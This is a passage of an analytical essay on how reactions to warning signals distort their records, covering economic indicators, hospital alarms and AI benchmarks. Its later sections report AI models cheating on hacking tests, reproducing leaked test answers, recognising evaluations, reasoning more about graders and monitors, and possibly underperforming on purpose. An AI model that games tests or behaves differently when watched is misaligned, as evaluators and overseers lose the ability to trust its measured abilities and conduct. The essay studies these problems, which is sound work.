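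*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) studies markets in which each investor knows only part of the truth. Risk-averse investors trade more if they expect the government to use its own information to support struggling firms, because the support reduces their possible losses. This makes prices more informative. If the government relies more on prices instead, this protection weakens, investors trade less, and prices become less informative. For moderate rescues, the government does best if it commits in advance to using prices less than it will later want to.

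If the government instead makes bad situations worse for investors, for example by closing weak banks, its reliance on prices makes them more informative. How much official attention damages a signal therefore depends on how officials respond to it. Both papers are theoretical, and neither estimates how much information real prices have lost.

#### Measured cases

The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, made the gap a common guide to how much extra capital banks should hold during credit booms. The suggested requirement begins when the gap reaches two percentage points and rises gradually until the gap reaches ten, which avoids the sudden jump that can make a correct forecast impossible. The gap ought therefore to be a good test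 of whether acting on a warning changes an indicator's record, but the years since 2010 are weak evidence because banking crises are rare and national regulators don't have to follow the guide mechanically.

Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation for the officials who set interest rates. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) compared the staff's year-ahead forecasts with actual inflation from 1974 to 2016, using moving ten-year windows. For each window, they estimated how much higher inflation turned out to be when the forecast was one percentage point higher. Ideally, inflation would also be one point higher.

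The estimate was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and again at the end of the 1990s. It then fell sharply, became clearly negative by the mid-2000s, and was indistinguishable from zero in roughly the last quarter of the period. In those later windows, a higher forecast no longer signaled higher inflation.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that policy responses could produce this pattern even if forecasters do their job well. In their model, the forecaster doesn't know exactly how strongly policymakers will respond. A bold forecast provokes a larger and less predictable response, so the forecaster minimises errors by reacting less to new information. The link between forecast and outcome can then become very weak or even negative. As uncertainty about the policy response disappears, outcomes again move one for one with forecasts.

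They don't claim this is the only explanation. Other economists have attributed the errors to poor forecasting, or to forecasters who considered it worse to err in one direction than the other. Inflation was also much steadier in the 2000s than in the 1970s, which left less variation to forecast. The change is large and well measured, but nobody can say how much of it came from officials acting on the forecasts.

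### Hospital alarms

Hospital staff can respond to an alarm within minutes, and researchers can follow what happens to each patient. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to compare how well a patient's age and haemoglobin level predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and a low level can be a sign of serious bleeding, which doctors can treat. Yet low haemoglobin predicted death no better than chance, while age, which nobody can treat, was a far stronger predictor. Ellis and colleagues ask whether a doctor due to see a patient with low haemoglobin should examine the oldest patient on the ward instead.

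Their explanation is that doctors notice low haemoglobin and treat its cause, so the patients survive and the link with death disappears from the records. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it because it has no group of similar, untreated patients. Many people also live with mild anaemia for years, so haemoglobin might be a poor predictor of death within a day even without treatment.

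The explanation matters because developers often train new warning systems on old hospital records. If staff rescued patients who set off earlier alarms, those patients appear in the records as people who were never in danger. A system trained on these records may learn to find patients who will die regardless of treatment and miss those whom treatment could save. It could still appear more accurate than the alarm it was meant to replace.

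#### A worse record doesn't prove success

An indicator's declining record does not necessarily mean that people are preventing the events it warns of, because they can act on a warning without improving the outcome. Ellis and colleagues report that computer alerts for sudden kidney injury changed what doctors did in two randomised trials. Doctors used a recommended package of treatments more often in the first trial, and more often stopped drugs that can damage the kidneys in the second. Neither trial found that patients did better. In the first trial's non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

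An alarm can therefore be correct, and staff can act on it, without any benefit to the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking how often staff follow a system's recommendations. If they follow them closely and the predicted events stop happening, the system may seem less accurate because staff are preventing those events. If they mostly ignore the recommendations, prevention can't explain much of the decline in accuracy. A trial that randomly assigns hospitals or wards to use the system is more convincing, because it shows how many events occur without the system.

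#### A good record doesn't prove benefit

Some warning systems stay accurate because acting on their predictions helps cause the harm they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

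Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without treatment, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long with treatment and 20% without. The old policy treats fast-growing tumours, so the model separates groups with survival rates of 60% and 40%. The new policy leaves them untreated, which changes the rates to 60% and 20%. The additional deaths make the model look better. If the groups are equally large, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (counting ties as half) rises from 60% to 71%.

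Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes would reveal that something had changed. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them now survive. Even a model whose probabilities stay correct is not necessarily a good one, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has not changed those outcomes.

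The yield curve's stable record from 1988 to 2007 is also what we would expect if nobody was using the signal to prevent recessions. If Harvey is right that firms protected themselves after seeing the 2022 inversion, the predicted recession failed to arrive partly because they acted on the warning.

#### Retraining on the results

Updating the system with new data is a natural remedy that can entrench a mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide which patients get a scarce machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies the machine to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model gives certain stem-cell transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. Even if the machine improves enough to save such patients, the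 data will never show this, because none of them will have used it.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would not change it. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the new data never contradict the model, even though a different model might do much better.

Retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how steeply errors increase away from the best model, and β how strongly a shift in the data affects the training. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the banking-crisis example, with squared errors, this factor is 0.5, so each correction halved the remaining error. But stability doesn't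 show that the model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model can predict accurately by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and a good accuracy score doesn't show which it has done.

### AI capabilities and the harm they cause

If an AI company learns that its model can break into well-defended networks, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse or limit who has access. These safeguards may prevent attacks, but the model still has the ability. Acting on a warning can therefore make the signal look wrong if people judge it by whether harm occurs, but not if they judge it by whether the model has the ability.

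Suppose a hacking test flags 20 models, 15 of which really can break into hardened networks. Without safeguards, criminals would use six of the 20 in serious attacks. Safeguards stop five of those attacks. If the test is scored on whether the flagged models have the ability, 75% of its alarms are right (15 of 20), with or without safeguards. If it is scored on whether attacks happen, safeguards lower that figure from 30% (six of 20) to 5% (one of 20). Critics could then call the test alarmist, even though most of its alarms were right about ability and it helped prevent five attacks.

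OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra shows how the two scores can differ. The model's later success on the Zero Energy range confirmed the warning, and switching off the safeguards for that test was the right way to measure ability. A year with few real attacks would not make the warning wrong, because it concerned what the model could do. Such a year also would not show that the safeguards had worked, since attackers might not have tried or might have used other models.

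Woodford distinguished indicators that respond to the causes of a problem, whether or not anyone expects the problem to occur, from indicators that respond to people's expectations. He thought the second kind was the most likely to change its meaning once policymakers relied on it. Dangerous-capability evaluations are closer to the first kind, because a model doesn't become worse at breaking into a test network when the government has prepared for attacks.

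Forecasts of AI-caused damage are closer to the second. If an expert panel gives a low probability of a catastrophic cyberattack next year, the experts may think the models are weak, or that they are dangerous but companies will contain them. A government that took the low figure as a reason to relax its rules could remove the protection the experts had been counting on. The same problem arises with the bank that trades at 70 because investors expect a rescue. The panel's forecasts would be much less ambiguous if it were asked separately what models will be able to do and how much damage would follow with and without safeguards.

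However, prevention can also affect capability signals. If developers respond to an early warning by cancelling a training run or removing dangerous material from the training data, the capability may never appear. A correct warning would then look like a false alarm, even when scored on whether the capability appeared. This is more likely for early signals, such as trends and expert forecasts, than for tests of a finished model, because people can do more in response to an earlier warning.

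### Could published progress speed up AI?

Publicity might also make warnings of rapid progress come true. A steep published trend could persuade investors to pay for more computing power, or a company to move faster to keep up with a rival. As with the forecast that helped to cause the bank run, the warning's record would then improve because its readers had helped to bring about the capability jump it predicted.

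The evidence for this is indirect. Finance studies show that investors trade on published signals, but buying existing shares is very different from building a data centre. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) reviews research on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as public forecasts. He reports that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated, though they seem to be stronger among donors, party officials and other elites than among ordinary voters. He argues that they matter most when a signal is credible, lasts for some time and reaches people who are trying to anticipate one another. Rival AI companies and their investors fit that last description fairly well, but this is an argument by analogy.

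One of his examples also shows why the effect is hard to measure. After Joe Biden's televised debate in June 2024, one prediction market's implied chance that he would leave the presidential race rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Donors and politicians could see both the market and the debate, so their later behaviour doesn't reveal how much the market influenced them. Likewise, when a new AI model sets a record, investors and rivals can see the model itself, and they might spend just as much if nobody had published a score.

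A better test would compare models of similar ability, some with a widely publicised measurement and some without. Researchers could start with the leading models that METR did not measure, and check whether investment and rivals' release dates changed more after the release of models that it did. The sample would be small, and METR may not choose its models at random, so a modest effect would be easy to miss.

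Publicity could also encourage both racing and caution. If published progress attracted investment that raised the chance of a capability jump by ten percentage points, and prompted safety measures that lowered it by ten, the signal's record would look the same as if nobody had reacted.

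## When firms influence the numbers they are judged by

Investors, central banks and doctors respond to a signal in ways that change the outcome it predicts. A firm that outsiders judge by a number can also change the number itself. How easily it can do this depends on where the number comes from.

The yield curve's spread between long and short rates is a by-product of investors trading Treasury bonds to earn a return. Moving it takes enormous sums, and few people who have them would gain from making a recession look less likely. A bank's accounts, a borrower's credit file and an AI model's test score are different, because someone who produces or is the subject of the number gains or loses depending on its value. For that person or firm, improving the number is often easier than reducing the risk or raising the ability it is meant to measure.

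Institutions can influence both economic indicators and AI test results, but to different degrees. Central banks move long-term yields when they buy bonds, though not to mislead forecasters. An AI developer has less room to influence the result of a test that outsiders run on a released model than one it runs and reports itself.

### Mortgage lenders and the credit score

In 1997, American lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) to investors. By 2006 they sold almost 85%. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out whether the borrower is about to lose a job or the valuer has inflated the price of the house. Investors can't verify this information, so they price loans on figures they can check, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the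 house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that as lenders sold more of their loans, they stopped collecting the information that investors wouldn't pay for.

Interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rajan and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model of default to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Its predictions were too low by 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and by 25.5 points for 2006 loans. Refitting the model on all earlier years reduced the errors for 2005 and 2006 to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

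Falling house prices certainly caused some of the defaults, but the national house-price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, too late to explain the errors for 2004 loans. Even when Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained. Errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for loans with little paperwork, where a lender's private knowledge matters most. When they predicted defaults on low-paperwork loans from 1999 and 2000, before the boom in loan sales, the average error was close to zero. Other economists put more weight on analysts' failure to foresee the fall in house prices.

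This did not require lenders to falsify credit scores. The average score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, even as the loans got worse. A score of 620 still summarised a borrower's credit history, but it no longer implied that a lender had looked into everything else.

### Banks at year-end

Large banks briefly change the figures that regulators judge them by at the end of each year. Regulators require banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy to hold extra capital. They score each bank on 13 indicators, using year-end figures, and sort the scores into bands. Moving up a band raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank whose score is just above the threshold for a band can avoid that increase by shrinking slightly in late December, a practice known as window dressing.

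Bank activity falls at year-end anyway, partly because of the holidays and partly because other rules use the same date. To isolate the effect of the G-SIB rule, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*) compared banks close to the edge of a band with banks further away, before and after the rule took effect in 2016. Their quarterly data covered 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved similarly before the rule. Afterwards, banks close to an edge cut their derivatives contracts at year-end by significantly more than those further away.

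The rule accounted for a reduction of about €30 trillion in the face value of these contracts, which is around 5% of the world total and half of the usual year-end drop. The money at risk is far smaller than the face value. The effect was this large even though derivatives contribute only 6.67% of a bank's score. Results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, were similar but less robust.

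Other studies support the finding that incentives matter. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found larger year-end reductions at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Under a separate rule on borrowing, EU banks could report their position on the last day of the quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison showing that EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end much more than banks in those countries.

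The practice leads regulators to underestimate some banks' systemic importance. According to one estimate that Naylor and colleagues cite, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than their scores at neighbouring quarter-ends would have implied, and three of them stayed off the list of systemically important banks. Their year-end figures were accurate but unrepresentative of the rest of the year.

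### Google Flu Trends

A by-product can also fail without anyone trying to influence it. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used counts of certain web searches to estimate how many visits to the doctor were for flu-like illness, before official figures came out. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 paper in *Science* by David Lazer and colleagues, reported that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the official figure.

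News coverage of flu may have led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to Google's own search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone who searched for a cough might then search for flu, and the system would count that as another sign of an epidemic. The way Google selected its search terms probably contributed too, since it chose them from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points. Google never published the full list of terms, so outsiders couldn't measure how much each cause contributed.

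Some AI indicators could drift in the same way. If a company made AI review the default for all code changes, the share of changes that AI both wrote and reviewed would jump even if the models had not improved.

### Test questions in the training data

AI developers train models on vast amounts of public text and code, which can include the questions and answers from public tests. This is called contamination, and it can be unintentional. A developer can also train a model towards a test without using its questions, for example by generating thousands of similar ones to train on or by training the model in the answer format that the test rewards. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a contaminated model may reproduce test questions word for word, while a model trained towards a test does well on it but worse on slightly altered versions.

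The usual way to measure the damage is to compare scores on public questions with scores on fresh ones of equal difficulty. Suppose a model can solve a share s of fresh questions and has memorised the answers to a share c of the public ones, with easy and hard questions equally likely to be among them. Its public score is

c + (1 − c)s,

so memory inflates the score by c(1 − s). A model that has memorised a quarter of the answers and can solve 60% of fresh questions scores 70%, or 10 points too high. Once it can solve 90% of fresh questions, the same amount of memory adds only 2.5 points. A shrinking gap between public and fresh scores therefore doesn't show that contamination has declined.

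#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create this version of SWE-bench in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

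OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One test required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

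The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning a detail from the project's later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The two defects make each other worse. Faulty tests reject correct solutions, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass them anyway, so near the top of the scale, higher scores increasingly reflect memory.

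Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much remembering answers raises models' scores. They disguised the problems by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, while checking that the program still behaved the same and had the same bug. The success rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

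Disguised code might just be harder to work with, so the researchers repeated the experiment on problems reported after the models were released. On these problems, the disguise made the models take more steps but didn't lower their success rate. This is good evidence that memory caused most of the drop on the older problems, unless the newer ones came from projects less familiar to the models. Most of the four models were small and cheap, and the effect on the leading models could be different.

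#### Recent signs of leakage

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar drops on 89 programming tasks after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These figures are harder to interpret because no one checked that the altered tasks were as difficult as the originals.

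The same study looked for hidden grading rules in what the models wrote while working. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor. When a separate probe asked it to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test checked in a task about harmonising music. Textbooks on harmony also give vocal ranges, however, so the model may have learned them there. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment with the same model family, in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

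The clearest evidence concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The study gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them had been in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one case it copied a spelling mistake.

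| Base model | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE went from the highest average to the lowest. The adjusted scores aren't estimates of true ability. They can be too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, or too high, because the method catches only word-for-word copies. Still, the drop is a serious problem for anyone who had treated ERNIE's original score as a sign of rapid progress.

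#### Are fresh questions enough?

New test questions help, but they often contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three older models on 580 code projects created after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 projects showed signs of memorisation, probably because programmers reuse code. The real number is smaller, since about 29 would have shown these signs by chance at the threshold used.

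According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe another remedy, which was to screen three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and exclude the suspect problems from the headline scores. This should make the scores more accurate, but it also lets the company choose which problems count towards its own results.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. The best score on the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would mean that at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some tasks had checks so lax that incomplete fixes passed, while others had hidden requirements that a model would have to guess or remember. Part of the 57-point rise reflected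 these defects rather than better programming ability, though nobody has worked out how much.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Contamination affects what a model has learned. A firm can also improve its published score by testing several models and reporting the best result. Some of the inflation occurs without any strategy, because the top-ranked model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

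*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimates the size of this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a test's questions and ranking the models on each one. Across 14 benchmarks, luck inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, it added about 0.9 points to a leading score of 79.2%. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this bias.

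Firms can also influence a ranking through private testing. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

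To measure the effect of this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margin of error was about plus or minus 20 points, so chance could easily produce that gap, but a company that could discard the lower score would have gained those places without a better model. With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Real versions differ, so part of the gain from testing 27 of them comes from finding one that voters actually prefer.

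They also measured how much training for this ranking helps. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same ranking, but the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their affiliation.

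Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for luck to become a plausible explanation for a lead. This number depends on how alike the versions are, because near-copies succeed and fail on the same questions and so give a company fewer chances to be lucky. In their examples, 27 related versions give as many chances as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the calculation hardly mattered, because 391 of the 394 leads that one model had over the next were too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tried only once.

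Firms could go further and interfere with the voting. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used public data to show that a company could raise its model's rank by voting strategically, using prompts that suit the model, or entering extra models that shift the other scores. This result doesn't show that any company has done so.

For an early warning of dangerous AI, most of these selection effects are small. A one-point error matters a great deal to a company that wants to claim first place, but it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy range while GPT-6 Astra always did.

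### False alarms or misses?

The direction of the error depends on what the firm wants the reading to be.

| Measure | Reading the firm prefers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk of a mortgage | Low | Miss |
| Systemic importance of a bank | Low | Miss |
| AI programming or mathematics test | High | False alarm |
| AI test of dangerous ability | Low if it triggers costly safeguards, high if it helps to sell the model | Either |

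Inflated scores on skill tests produce false alarms only if the inflation changes. If contamination added five points to every model's score, the trend would be just as steep and a jump in capability would look just as large. A false alarm comes when one model was trained on far more of the test than earlier models were. ERNIE's base model, for example, was trained on far more of the test than its rivals were. If developers instead remove test material from their training data just as models improve, the drop in inflation may cancel out the improvement and hide a real jump.

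Tests of danger are harder to classify because companies can have reasons to want either a low or a high reading. A high reading can oblige a company to delay a release or pay for more security. But hacking ability is also a selling point, because customers can use it to find flaws they want to fix. Companies also sometimes publish unwelcome readings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or hacking abilities in their models. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra its own highest rating for hacking. These cases suggest that companies don't always steer such tests towards low readings, though outsiders can't see how many borderline results companies judged to be low.

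### Too little effort in testing

A company can get a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, without falsifying anything, by not trying very hard to get the model to perform at its best. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes improving the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more attempts and giving the model more computing power. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability, but it may fail only because the evaluator gave up too soon.

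Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The effect of elicitation can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which, on some tasks, the way evaluators ran a model changed the results much more than the choice of model version did. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company's network, AISI found that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the limit AISI sets for its separate hacking tasks. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most informative about serious attacks.

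The Decoder reports that when AISI tested leading models on seven benchmarks, more computing power raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models gained the most. Testing with a fixed budget will therefore understate the capabilities of the newest models more than those of older ones, which also hides part of any acceleration. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

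None of this shows that companies weaken their tests on purpose. AISI has no product to sell, yet its capped tests also understate what models can do. Limited money and time, and the wish to compare new results with old ones, are enough to explain much of the under-testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case, whoever runs them. A company's incentives matter because they affect how keen it is to correct the problem.

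Companies reply that they already guard against this. One company's safety framework commits it to adjusting models, giving them tools and refining its prompts to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this commitment at 50%, because the company doesn't show that its efforts match those of a determined attacker. Outside testers have responded by asking for versions of models without safeguards, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability, and by making small changes to a model's internals to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

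Cheating could also make models look more capable than they are. According to The Decoder, AISI found that models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on its hacking tests. A model may also find the answers online during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from contamination, in which the model has already seen the answers in training. Evaluators who read the records of a run can catch cheating and discount it, but they have no comparable record of what a model would have done with ten times the budget. Deliberate underperformance by the model is a separate problem.

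### Choosing when to publish

Even an accurate score gives outsiders no warning if the company keeps it private. Companies usually announce results when they release a model, and Mogensen and Stockton report Ajeya Cotra's concern that a company could already have a much stronger model by then. In one scenario she cites, *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its best models to speed up its own research but releases products slightly better than its rivals', keeping its real lead secret. The trend in public results would look steady during that period.

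If every company waited six months before publishing, outsiders would see the same trend but have six months less warning. Changes in the delay, however, distort the trend. If a company improving at the Epoch Capabilities Index's earlier pace of 14 points a year dropped its usual six-month delay and published its newest model at once, it would appear to jump by an extra seven points, although its progress had been steady. If it began to wait longer just as its progress sped up, the published scores might not show the acceleration at all.

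Competition for customers gives companies a reason to release models early, while the risk of misuse, or the chance to use a strong model in private, gives them a reason to wait. OpenAI's early warning about GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can warn of a dangerous ability before putting the model on sale. Outsiders don't know how often companies stay silent, because the evidence is inside the companies. An inflated score for a released model is easier to correct than a result the company never published, because outsiders can test the model again. Cotra would like companies to report their best internal scores on a regular schedule, whether or not they have anything to release.

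## When an AI model recognises that it is being tested

An economist who looks up the yield on a Treasury bond doesn't change it. Investors who know about the yield curve may trade differently, but they do so in the real market, and the price reflects it. In an AI evaluation, by contrast, the evaluator sets up a test, watches what the model does, and draws conclusions about other situations, such as ordinary use or a criminal's attack. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. This ability is called evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

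The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test from the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The gap was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to behave differently during tests, whereas an AI model could come to do so without anyone intending it.

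A model can recognise a test without saying so, and even when it does say so, it may behave no differently. Researchers use different methods to measure how well models recognise tests, how often they think about being tested and how this affects their behaviour, and the results often diverge.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers usually measure this ability by asking models whether they are looking at a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The study covered 13 benchmarks. After reading each record, a model answered up to five either-or questions, such as whether someone was more likely to use the output or to grade it. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

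Li and colleagues then calculated the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Results improved with newer models in all three closed families, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the current leaders probably score higher.

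The share of tests a model recognises depends on how much evidence it needs before it concludes that something is a test, just as a tornado forecaster's hit rate depends on the alarm level. A score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. If its scores for tests and for real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model that mistook 10% of real conversations for tests would recognise 39% of tests with an overall score of 0.76 and 67% with an overall score of 0.89.

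Tests are also rare compared with real use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model with a score of 0.89 mistakes only 1% of real conversations for tests. It would recognise 28% of the tests, but only about 3% of the conversations it identified as tests would actually be tests. If it held back whenever it suspected a test, most of the conversations affected would be with ordinary users. This is less reassuring for dangerous-capability evaluations, which may be much easier to recognise than the average test because they involve requests that ordinary users rarely make, such as breaking into a simulated company.

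The scores have some weaknesses. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Writing style also affects the scores. All the models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the conversations explained 11% of the variation in scores. Asking a model whether it sees a test may also make it suspicious, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unasked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

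Models recognise tests partly because they are familiar with the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models, most of them small. The best scored 0.714 on the same kind of measure, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. When some real requests were made to look like exam questions and some test questions like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. One model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. A model that reacts only to the format could still behave differently in a test, but evaluators could fix that by changing the format.

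### How often models think about being tested

Researchers measure this tendency by looking for mentions of testing in a model's answers and in its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. For *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked the o3 model through part of the training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. In tests of its conduct, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though nobody had trained it on tests of this kind. Reasoning about graders and monitors also rose more broadly, including in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't explain the broader rise.

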